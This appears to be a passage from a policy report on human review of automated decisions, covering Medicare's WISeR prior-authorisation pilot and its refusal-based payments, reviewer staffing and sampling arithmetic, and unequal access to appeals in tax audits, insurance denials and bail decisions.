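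## What effective review requires and costs

How many errors a reviewer corrects depends partly on working conditions, which the agency controls. The same caseworker might catch a wrongful denial in a two-hour review and miss it in a six-minute one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in EU institutions, sets out four conditions. Reviewers need a way to change the decision, enough information to judge it, the freedom to disagree, and the intention to protect the people affected. Much of this is expert advice illustrated by failures, though some of it has experimental support.

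### What a reviewer needs

There is little direct evidence that effective review requires more time, although time seems the most obvious requirement. The EDPS cites a paper on aviation arguing that time pressure can make automation bias worse. The EDPS also describes Poland's employment service, which used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Staff could change the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. These problems occurred together, so the effect of giving staff more time cannot be isolated in the Polish case.

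There is better evidence that reviewers need information beyond the machine's output. In the child-protection studies, staff who had heard the allegation could tell when a score did not fit the family. An explanation of the output is a poor substitute for such information. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of which included a software recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that a benefit was refused for "income above the limit" knows the reason for the refusal but needs a payslip to check it.

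Reviewers clearly need the authority to overrule the software, since someone who can't change a decision can't correct it. The Polish staff formally had this authority, but their managers took it away in practice. Experts therefore advise protecting reviewers from any penalty for overriding the software.

Rewards for agreeing can do similar damage. In experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave some participants recommendations from either a fair or an unfair AI system. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, managers set targets for the number of debt notices, and many employees issued the notices without properly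 checking them.

EDPS also suggests having reviewers record their own view before they see the software's, as some radiologists do. This advice rests mostly on expert opinion, but it fits the result from the Greek teachers, who saw a wrong score first and stayed too close to it. Recording views first would also let an agency measure the software's influence. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 applications on their own but only 10 after seeing the software's refusals, the software has changed 20 decisions, and an investigator could check whether those changes were right.

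Reviewers may still lose concentration when errors are rare. If one denial in 200 is wrong, someone who reviews 20 a day will see a wrongful one about once every two weeks. Airport X-ray screeners face the same problem, so some systems insert fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately show screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could add invented wrongful denials to its reviewers' files, which would keep the reviewers alert and give a running estimate of their correction rate.

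### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare began testing a guaranteed reviewer on a large scale in January 2026. Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs directly, had seldom required doctors to get approval before treating patients. Under a pilot called WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now get approval for 13 services or have their claims checked before payment. The pilot could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

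The services include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, considers them prone to fraud or overuse. That concern has some basis, because Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation republished by Local News Matters.

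In each state, a private company uses software to assess the medical records that doctors submit. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. A licensed clinician must review every refusal before the company issues it. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.

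The company's answer largely determines whether Medicare pays. According to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), Medicare's regional contractors will deny any claim that follows a refused request, although the usual appeals remain available. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson reports for Newsweek that GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

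### How the payment formula rewards refusals

The companies earn money only when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the payment for a refused request starts from a benchmark, the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality score. Terzo reports that companies can earn up to 20% of the savings. If the benchmark after the discount were $1,000, a refusal could earn a company $200.

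CMS has tried to discourage wrongful denials by auditing the companies' decisions and paying nothing for a denial that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service and must pay to handle every resubmission, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time.

These safeguards work only if doctors keep challenging denials. Suppose a company gains $200 from each wrongful denial that stands and loses $50 in extra work on each one that a doctor gets overturned. The company then profits from wrongful denials unless doctors get at least 80% of them overturned. Doctors might do so when resubmitting is easy, but in private Medicare plans people appealed only 11.5% of denials in 2024.

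The penalty for poor quality is also small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% would more than recover the loss if it had over 11% more refusals that stood. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot, which is a stronger deterrent if companies expect CMS to do it.

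The formula pays the company rather than the clinician. A clinician on a fixed salary whose employer never counts approvals might be largely free of the incentive, but one with a target for refusals would not be. CMS's published safeguards require clinicians to be licensed but do not cover how companies pay or assess them.

### Refusals, delays and complaints

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and more than 800 in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). Accounts of the first release differ on how many requests the companies refused. EFF counts more than 20,000 refusals by two companies in the first three months, but Terzo gives 5,944 for two companies over the same length of time. According to EFF, Virtix Health, the Washington company, refused more requests than it approved.

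In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Private Medicare plans approve about 92%, according to EFF's legal complaint, cited in the law firm briefing *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). CMS chose services for the pilot that it thought doctors overused, so comparing these rates is not a fair test of accuracy. A higher refusal rate could mean that the pilot is working as intended or that companies are refusing too much.

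The evidence of delay is stronger. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that "459 cases are awaiting a decision letter", some for 23 days. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that no decision letters had gone out. Ohio's Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

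Doctors also complained about the reasons given for refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor who wanted to inject a patient's neck received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the software invents facts, though Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of this. If the doctors' accounts are right, a clinician approved each of these refusals without noticing that it contradicted the file. Two complaints out of thousands of refusals can't show how often this happens, but Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

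CMS replied that licensed clinicians decide every refusal using evidence-based procedures. Abe Sutton, who runs the part of CMS responsible for the pilot, said the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that CMS was resolving the payment backlogs. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said neither had affected its clinical reviews.

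### What the clinicians contribute

None of these figures measures how much difference the clinicians make. If a company issued 700 refusals, its clinicians might have rejected 300 of the 1,000 refusals the software proposed, or 5 of 705. CMS could distinguish these cases by publishing how often clinicians disagree with the software and how long they spend on each file. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) lists the reviewers' time and authority among EFF's concerns.

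The Texas figures may show only that challenges to refusals often succeed, not that a guaranteed reviewer catches errors. If both percentages refer to all requests, reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. Crowell & Moring describes this as human review correcting the AI. But if a clinician had already reviewed the initial refusals, as CMS requires, the later approvals came from resubmissions or further discussion, and some may have been granted only because doctors sent missing documents the second time.

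Even if clinicians often disagreed with the software, they might be wrong to do so. CMS could check by having independent doctors judge a random sample of cases in which the software proposed a refusal, including those that clinicians approved, without seeing the software's or the clinician's answer. The results would show how often clinicians corrected the software's mistakes and how often they wrongly overrode it. CMS already audits the companies' decisions, so it could add this test at modest cost.

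Outsiders have had trouble getting even simpler figures. When Think Global Health asked the companies about refusals, Humata and Cohere Health, the Texas company, referred its questions to CMS. Democrats in Congress pressed CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

It is also unclear whether the software made refusals more common than human reviewers alone would have. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, thinks the limited evidence from other insurers suggests that such software does, but notes that researchers know little about how accurate AI is at this task. The pilot introduced software, prior approval and payment for refusals at the same time, so even a careful before-and-after comparison could not separate their effects.

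### How many reviewers an agency needs

Suppose an agency issues 100,000 refusals a year, and a full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reading files after holidays, training and meetings. The number of reviewers it needs is

refusals × minutes per refusal ÷ 60 ÷ 1,500.

If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, the $100 review in the first break-even example takes two hours. The table compares that review with faster ones, using the example's $5,000 losses, 2% false override rate and 10% automated error rate, and assuming that reviewers with less time correct fewer errors. The correction rates are invented, because nobody has measured how they change with review time in a benefits office.

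| Minutes per refusal | Reviewers needed | Cost per year | Correction rate | Yearly gain or loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | $0.5 million | 10% | $4.5 million loss |
| 30 | 33 | $2.5 million | 30% | $3.5 million gain |
| 120 | 133 | $10 million | 50% | $6 million gain |

On these assumptions, only the cheapest review does more harm than good. Its reviewers correct 1,000 wrongful refusals but overturn 1,800 correct ones. An agency that can afford only seven reviewers would do better to have them review 5,000 of the refusals for two hours each.

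Agencies often cannot hire the staff they need. During the pandemic, state unemployment offices received up to 33 times their normal number of claims, according to Ho and colleagues. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its usual staff, but its staffing grew by only 42% between 2020 and 2021. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants across the country waited over a month for their first payment.

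Even a small shortage of reviewers also creates a growing backlog. If the agency in the example has 5% too few reviewers, about 5,000 refusals will be waiting after a year, and a new case will wait almost three weeks for review. If it has fewer than half the reviewers it needs, the wait will be more than a year.

Human decision-making sometimes fails for reasons other than pandemic demand. Ho and colleagues say food-aid applications rose by only about 10% during the pandemic, yet nearly half of the refusals in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, the Missouri food-aid case, people lost benefits for missing interviews that the office had too few staff to hold.

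If Missouri had bought eligibility software and promised that a human would review each refusal, the reviewers might have had to come from the same overstretched office, and their reviews would have taken time away from interviewing applicants. A guarantee without new staff can therefore move wrongful denials to another part of the process. It could still help if the software saved more staff time than the reviews used.

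### Delay as a loss

A person can suffer a serious loss before getting the right decision. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mail carrier in Washington, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. The WISeR pilot refused it on 4 March 2026 and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. Appeal statistics would count his case as a corrected error, although between the two decisions he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. He could walk again after the injection.

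His story comes from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, which also reports on a survey of 16 hospitals in the state. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and nearly 100 of their patients were waiting for injections. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose money when treatment is refused under it, so neither is a neutral source, but CMS's own letters confirm long delays. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost treatment they needed.

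Delay can also cost the government money. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval for a back procedure arrived.

A slow review can help or harm someone, depending on what they receive while they wait. Under *Goldberg*, a welfare recipient kept getting paid until the hearing, so a delay cost the government money. An applicant such as Marie Noon gets nothing until someone approves her application. For applicants, the cost of one review, *C* in the break-even formula, should therefore include the harm from waiting as well as the reviewer's wages.

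Delay does much less harm if reviewers see only the refusals. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 applicants qualify, review takes four weeks, and each week of waiting costs a qualified person $50 in late fees and borrowing. If every application waits for review, the delay costs qualified people $16 million. If the software approves most people immediately and only its 20,000 proposed refusals wait, 2,000 of which are wrong, that cost falls to $400,000.

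An agency can also decide who bears the consequences of a missed deadline. Before the pilot began, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Medicare may have paid for some unnecessary treatment, but patients did not have to wait for unfinished software. A rule that treated any request still undecided after 72 hours as approved would work the same way and give CMS a strong reason to make sure companies hired enough clinicians. The rule would be riskier for skin substitutes, because a dishonest supplier could flood a company with requests and wait for the deadline to pass.

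### Sampling and routing

An agency that cannot afford a two-hour review of every refusal can review either a random sample or the refusals that the software rates as least certain. Suppose again that 10,000 of its 100,000 refusals are wrong. The software marks 20,000 refusals as uncertain, and 6,000 of those are wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals they review and mistakenly overturn 2% of the correct ones.

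| Refusals that get a two-hour review | Reviewers needed | Wrongful denials corrected | Wrongly refused people who get no review | Yearly gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 133 | 5,000 | None | $6 million |
| The 20,000 uncertain ones | 27 | 3,000 | 4,000 | $11.6 million |
| A random 1,000 | About 1 | 50 | 9,900 | $60,000 |

Routing uncertain cases to reviewers gives the best result here because those cases have a 30% error rate. The other 80,000 refusals have a 5% error rate, which is below the 7.7% break-even rate, so reviewing them would cost more than it saved. Someone who believes in a right to a human decision would still object that 4,000 wrongly refused people would not get one.

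The design depends on the software flagging cases where it might be wrong. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when someone's records conflict with their declared income, but warns that systems often can't detect when a case is beyond their abilities. Michigan's software had not registered that Noon was disabled, so it could have applied the wrong income formula and still assigned the result full confidence. If the software's confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, the 20,000 cases it selected would include only about 2,000 of the 10,000 wrongful denials, about as many as a random sample of that size would.

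Random sampling corrects very few individual errors, and the EDPS notes that it usually finds them only after the harm has happened. Sampling is valuable mainly because it can expose a fault shared by many decisions, which the agency can then fix for everyone.

Sampling and routing work better together. The agency could review all 20,000 uncertain refusals and a random 500 of the confident ones. If about 25 of the 500 were wrong, the 5% estimate would be about right. If 100 were wrong, the agency would know that its software was overconfident and that reviewers needed to see many more cases.

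### Oversight that loosens in stages

Agencies can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician might have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. If the AI could choose only from a short list of topical treatments, most mistakes would do limited harm.

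If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. As a rough rule, an agency can divide three by the break-even error rate to find how many error-free cases it needs before it loosens review. With a break-even rate of 7.7%, the agency needs about 40 cases. If a wrongful denial costs $50,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.8% and the agency needs about 375.

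This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record over 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. It also assumes that the early cases resemble the later ones. If one applicant in 100 has no fixed address, the first 100 cases will include about one such person, too few to show whether the software treats that group correctly.

An agency that used the same stages for benefits would have to change which decisions get reviewed. In the prescribing example, the physician checks the prescriptions the AI approves, because the first stage protects patients from unsuitable treatment. A benefits reviewer would need to check refusals instead, and the agency should count only refusals toward its first 100 cases.

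The agency would also need a rule for tightening review again. Suppose an update raises the software's error rate from 1% to 10%. A weekly sample of 50 refusals would include five errors on average and almost certainly at least one. But if the rate rose only to 3%, about one weekly sample in five would contain no errors, and the agency might take several weeks to notice the change. Meanwhile, the software would be wrongly refusing three times as many people as before. It would be safer to treat a major update as new software and return to reviewing every refusal until the updated version has its own record.

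## Who faces automated decisions and who obtains review

A program can make mistakes at the same rate for two groups and still do more lasting harm to one of them, if people in that group find it much harder to get mistakes corrected. When review happens only on request, a person has to learn of the decision, know that she can contest it, ask in time, present a case and manage until someone answers. If 80% of one group and 60% of another get through each of these five steps, about a third of the first group would complete all five, compared with only 8% of the second.

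Researchers have measured some stages much better than others. Most of their evidence comes from American taxes and health insurance, and the insurance studies do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

### Whom the software selects

Some people are more likely than others to face an automated decision in the first place. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, examined three American systems in *Automating Inequality* (2018). One decided welfare eligibility in Indiana, another ranked homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and the third scored families reported to child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She argues that such tools continue an older practice of monitoring and punishing the poor. But she chose systems that deal with poor people, so her cases can't show how much more often the poor face automation than everyone else.

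*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated from each person's name and neighbourhood how likely they were to be Black. They checked their assumptions against a smaller set of records in which people had stated their own race.

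Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit the IRS pays to low- and moderate-income workers. The IRS selects EITC claims for audit largely by software. Even among EITC claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to be audited, and the gap remained among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting returns. Software designed to find wrongly claimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others. Software designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind picked them less often, because the claimants who owed most tended to be non-Black people hiding business income. The disparity therefore came largely from what the IRS had set its software to find. Treasury's Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee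 (2024), a group of outside advisers, thought pressure on the IRS to crack down on overpayments had influenced that choice.

Missing data probably made the gap worse. The IRS uses other government records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and those records lack the father's Social Security number more often when he is Black or Hispanic.

Insurers also deny some groups' claims more often than others'. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, studied 1.5 million privately insured patients who sought care such as diabetes screening or contraception between 2017 and 2020. The denial rate was 2.11% for patients with household incomes below $30,000 and 1.02% for those with at least $100,000. It was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.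 After the researchers adjusted for the service, the area and the insurer, the poorest patients still had 43% higher odds of a denial than the richest, and the racial differences were smaller but remained.

Many of these denials followed billing errors by the doctor's office. If poorer patients' doctors had less help with paperwork, an insurer's software could deny those patients' claims more often while applying the same rule to everyone.

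### What the IRS has changed

The IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023. In 2024, it began using a new scoring model and cut new EITC audits by 53%, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector that oversees the agency. The IRS also planned two trials of machine-learning models. One would compare a model with the existing software at finding wrongly claimed credits. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses, in line with what Elzayn and colleagues had found.

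The cut in audits spared many people of every race, but it doesn't by itself make selection more equal. If the IRS audited 3% of one group and 1% of another and then halved both rates, it would still audit the first group at three times the rate of the second. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results showing whether its new methods had narrowed the gap, and it had set no target for doing so. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

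### When silence counts as an answer

An audit can lead to an adverse decision without anyone examining the evidence. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Michigan's MiDAS software similarly issued fraud findings when people didn't answer its questionnaires.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* cites IRS research that found Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters. GAO adds that low-income people may be harder to reach, for instance because they move often. Elzayn and colleagues note that low-income people may also struggle to understand the notice, find the documents or get expert help.

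The IRS has also counted these unanswered audits as successes, because it judges how well it selects returns partly by how many audits change the tax owed, and disallowing a claim when nobody replies counts as a change. Suppose it audits 100 people in each of two groups, and a third of those who reply turn out to have claimed wrongly. If 60 people reply in the first group and 90 in the second, the IRS will find 20 wrong claims in the first and 30 in the second. Adding the people who didn't reply brings the number of changes to 60 and 40, so the first group looks worse even though the error rate among those who replied is the same.

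GAO warned that planners who rely on past results could select more returns from people who tend not to answer. It recommended excluding cases without a reply from the rate, and the IRS agreed. An agency measuring its software's error rate would also need to exclude them, because a missing reply is not evidence that the software was right.

### Knowing that review exists

In a KFF survey, 69% of people with a denied health insurance claim did not know if they had appeal rights, and 86% did not know which government agency could help (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*). About 84% did something about their biggest insurance problem, such as calling the insurer or asking a friend, but only 15% filed a formal appeal.

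Among people who had seen a doctor or other provider more than ten times in a year, 27% had a claim denied, compared with 14% of those with fewer than three visits. Pollitz and colleagues point out that the people who most need to appeal may be too sick to do it well.

Knowledge of the right to challenge a bill also varies with income. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) presents a 2023 survey of working-age adults. Among those who did not challenge a bill for care they thought their insurance covered, 58% of people on low incomes were unsure they had the right to do so, compared with 45% of people on high incomes. Richer people more often said that they lacked the time or that the amount was too small to bother with. A clearer letter might therefore help people on low incomes more.

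Yet people on low and high incomes challenged their bills at almost the same rate (46% and 48%). A bill of a few hundred dollars matters more to a poor family, which may give the family more reason to look into its options. The survey also counted any contact with the doctor's office or insurer as a challenge, so it may have missed differences in who files a formal appeal.

Some states run programmes that help people with insurance appeals. Only 3% of people with insurance problems had contacted one, although 79% of insured adults said they would be at least somewhat likely to do so. Connecticut required insurers to put a plain notice about its programme on the front page of every denial, and referrals rose. Many states have no such programme, and Congress had not funded the programmes since 2010.

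### Asking and winning

The income gap is clearer in formal disputes than in the survey. Horný and his colleagues later studied denials under employers' plans and plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Households earning less than $50,000 were the least likely to contest a denial and the least likely to win, according to HealthExec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*. Richer patients may have had stronger cases, better-documented claims or different kinds of denial, so the gap in success doesn't prove that insurers favoured them.

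Often the doctor's office, not the patient, asks for a denied claim to be reviewed. When an insurer refuses to pay for care that a patient has already received, the office can correct the claim and resubmit it. Hoagland and colleagues found that doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of denied claims for preventive care. A patient's chance of review can therefore depend on how many billing staff her doctor employs.

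Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, used 234 million claims from 2019 to compare safety-net providers, the doctors and hospitals that serve many poor patients, with other providers. For doctors' services, insurers first denied 13.6% of safety-net claims, measured by value, and 9.2% of others. They later paid 46.2% of what they had denied safety-net doctors and 51.3% of what they had denied other doctors, so the final denial rates were 7.3% and 4.5%.

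Most of that final gap came from the first decision, so fewer initial denials would have helped much more than better access to appeals. If safety-net doctors had also recovered 51.3% of their denials, their final denial rate would have been about 6.6%, which would have closed only a quarter of the gap.

The pattern was similar for hospital stays but not for hospital outpatient care, where safety-net providers recovered more of their denied claims than other providers did (57.8% against 50.9%) and ended up with a slightly lower final denial rate. Weinreb and Landon could not see why insurers denied claims, but they suggest that safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff, weaker contracts with insurers, patients whose coverage changes more often, or different billing and treatment practices. Much of the immediate loss from a denial falls on the provider rather than the patient.

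According to *Adaptable Due Process*, many welfare recipients who work have to risk their jobs to attend a benefit hearing, and few can expect a lawyer's help. Holding the hearing by telephone in the evening would remove the risk to their jobs, but it wouldn't get them a lawyer.

### Reversal rates by type of insurance

Insurers in three parts of the American health insurance system must now publish how often they reverse refusals to approve treatment in advance. These parts include Medicaid managed care, in which states pay plans to cover people on Medicaid, and the federal marketplace, which sells plans under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers.

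| Type of insurance | Non-urgent requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned | Range among large insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | 40% to more than 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | 22% to 81% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | 16% to 54% |

The figures can't show that insurers take appeals from older people more seriously than appeals from the poor. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two systems. A federal inspector has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal. The programmes also cover different patients who need different treatments, and some reversals may have happened only because a doctor sent a missing document.

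Insurers also do not have to publish how many appeals they receive, and without that number a high reversal rate can be mistaken for good protection. Suppose two programmes each refuse 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly, and decide every appeal correctly. In the first, 100 people appeal and 67 win. In the second, 300 people appeal and 129 win. The second programme has a lower reversal rate, 43% compared with 67%, but corrects almost twice as many mistakes.

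Because the counts are missing, KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members. An insurer with many members and hardly any appeals can therefore affect the average more than one with thousands. The wide ranges within each type of insurance also suggest that a patient's chances may depend on the insurer as much as on the type.

### Getting through the wait

In the survey that Gupta presents, half of those who appealed a refusal of care eventually got some or all of the treatment, or a similar one, approved. But 59% of everyone with a refusal said it delayed care for them or a family member, and 47% of those with a delay said the health problem got worse. So about 28% of people with a refusal reported both a delay and worsening health. These figures come from patients' own accounts, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

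Poorer people usually have less to live on while they wait. The IRS typically freezes any unpaid refund during an audit, and Elzayn and colleagues note that this puts the most strain on those with the lowest incomes. A household that needs a $3,000 refund for rent may have to borrow if it has to wait four months. Staff cuts could lengthen the waits. The IRS's enforcement arm had lost roughly 5,000 employees going into 2026 and expected to lose another 5,000, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

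### Huq's argument that appeals favour the better-off

Some critics think a right to review could make these inequalities worse. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate, a school qualification whose final exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic. Its organisers estimated grades for 175,000 students from coursework and past data, and students could not appeal the predicted part. The United Kingdom similarly switched to data-driven grades for A-levels, the exams used for university entrance.

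Huq supposes that the predicted grades favour wealthy schools and that students can appeal. Wealthier families would probably contest more of the low grades, including some that were right, and reviewers would mistakenly raise a few of those. Nobody would contest the grades that were too high, which would also belong mostly to wealthier students. Individual appeals would therefore widen the advantage the software had created. Huq would instead require audits of the whole system.

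His argument is strongest when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a reviewer wrongly raises one applicant's grade, another applicant may lose a university place. Medicaid doesn't have a fixed number of places, so reversing a mistaken denial for a wealthier applicant doesn't directly take coverage from a poorer one, though the review may use staff time.

Huq predicts that better-off people will be more likely to appeal, but doesn't measure whether they are. The study of contested insurance denials supports him, while the survey of unexpected bills found hardly any difference by income. Outpatient claims at safety-net hospitals showed the opposite pattern. Appeals may often favour the better-off, but how much depends on what is at stake and who requests the review.

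The main objection to abolishing appeals is that wealthier people would still have other ways to challenge a decision, while the worst-off would have none. Even without a right to appeal, thousands of people signed a petition about the Baccalaureate grades, and others threatened lawsuits over the A-level grades. Poor students are least able to afford a lawsuit, so removing a free appeal could hurt them most. Kaminski and Urban call for both appeals and checks on the whole system.

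### Equal errors, unequal correction

In a hypothetical example, an agency refuses 10,000 people in each of two groups, and 1,000 of the refusals in each group are wrong. In group A, 40% of the wrongly refused people ask for review, but in group B only 10% do. Reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see in each group. The table shows how many people remain wrongly refused under different rules.

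| Rule | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Review on request | 800 | 950 | 150 |
| Careful review of every refusal | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Quick review of every refusal, correcting a fifth of mistakes | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Quick review of every refusal, then careful review on request | 640 | 760 | 120 |

Review on request leaves group B with 150 more wrongful refusals than group A, even though neither the software nor the reviewers treat the groups differently. Abolishing review would close this gap, but 200 more people in group A and 50 more in group B would be wrongly refused. Someone who cares about how group B fares, and not only how it compares with group A, should keep the appeals unless the money would help group B more elsewhere.

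Giving every refusal a human review automatically closes the gap and helps both groups, but it costs more. At the $100 price in the first break-even example, reviewing all 20,000 refusals would cost the agency $2 million. Review on request would cost $140,000 for 1,400 reviews if 5% of the rightly refused people also ask. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct refusals they review, automatic review would also raise the number of false overrides from 18 to 360.

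The quick review in the table is a cheaper option. Compared with review on request, it leaves group A no better off but corrects 150 more mistakes in group B. Adding careful review on request helps both groups further but brings back most of the gap between them. This assumes that the people the quick review misses are as likely to ask for careful review, and as easy to help, as anyone else.

Medicare Advantage's automatic review is narrower than any of these because it begins only after someone has appealed and lost. It helps people who would have given up after the first appeal, but not those who never appealed.

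Automatic review closes the gap in the example only because reviewers spot mistakes equally well in both groups. Suppose group B's mistakes more often come from missing records, like the fathers' Social Security numbers in the tax data. A reviewer who reads only the file might correct half of the mistakes in group A but only a fifth of those in group B. That would leave 500 people wrongly refused in group A and 800 in group B. Both groups would be better off than with review on request, but the gap between them would double to 300. To narrow it, the reviewer would have to ask people in group B, in a language they understand, for the missing facts before confirming the refusal.

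## Whether reviewers narrow or widen gaps between groups

Even when everyone gets a review, the result can depend on which group a person belongs to. Reviewers can create a gap that the software did not have if they give one group the benefit of the doubt more often than another, or shrink a gap if they notice that the software is too harsh on a group. Researchers have found evidence of both, and in some experiments people passed on the software's bias.

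Some studies show only how software affects staff decisions. In the Colorado child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills found that giving teams a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. They suggest that the score prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children. This result is a good reason to give staff the score, but it doesn't show that their decisions are fairer than decisions based on the score alone.

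### Leniency given selectively

Bail judges in Kentucky decide by telephone, usually within a few minutes, after a court officer describes the case. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. Judges could depart from it by saying a few words. Albright compared the judges' decisions with what would have happened if risk level alone had decided every case, with money bail only for high-risk defendants.

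| Share of defendants spared money bail | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the risk level had decided | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.3 points |
| After the judges decided | 36.7% | 46.0% | 9.3 points |

Judges were less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score, so differences in risk do not explain the wider gap.

However, judges widened the gap in percentage points but narrowed it as a ratio. They demanded money bail far more often than the law recommended, whatever the defendant's race. If they had followed the risk level, 8.5% of Black defendants and 5.2% of white defendants would have faced money bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points and a ratio of 1.6 to 1. In practice 63.3% and 54% did, a gap of 9.3 points and a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Percentage points better reflect how many people the judges' choices harmed. Out of every 1,000 defendants of each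 race, judges imposed money bail on 548 more Black defendants and 488 more white defendants than if they had followed the risk level.

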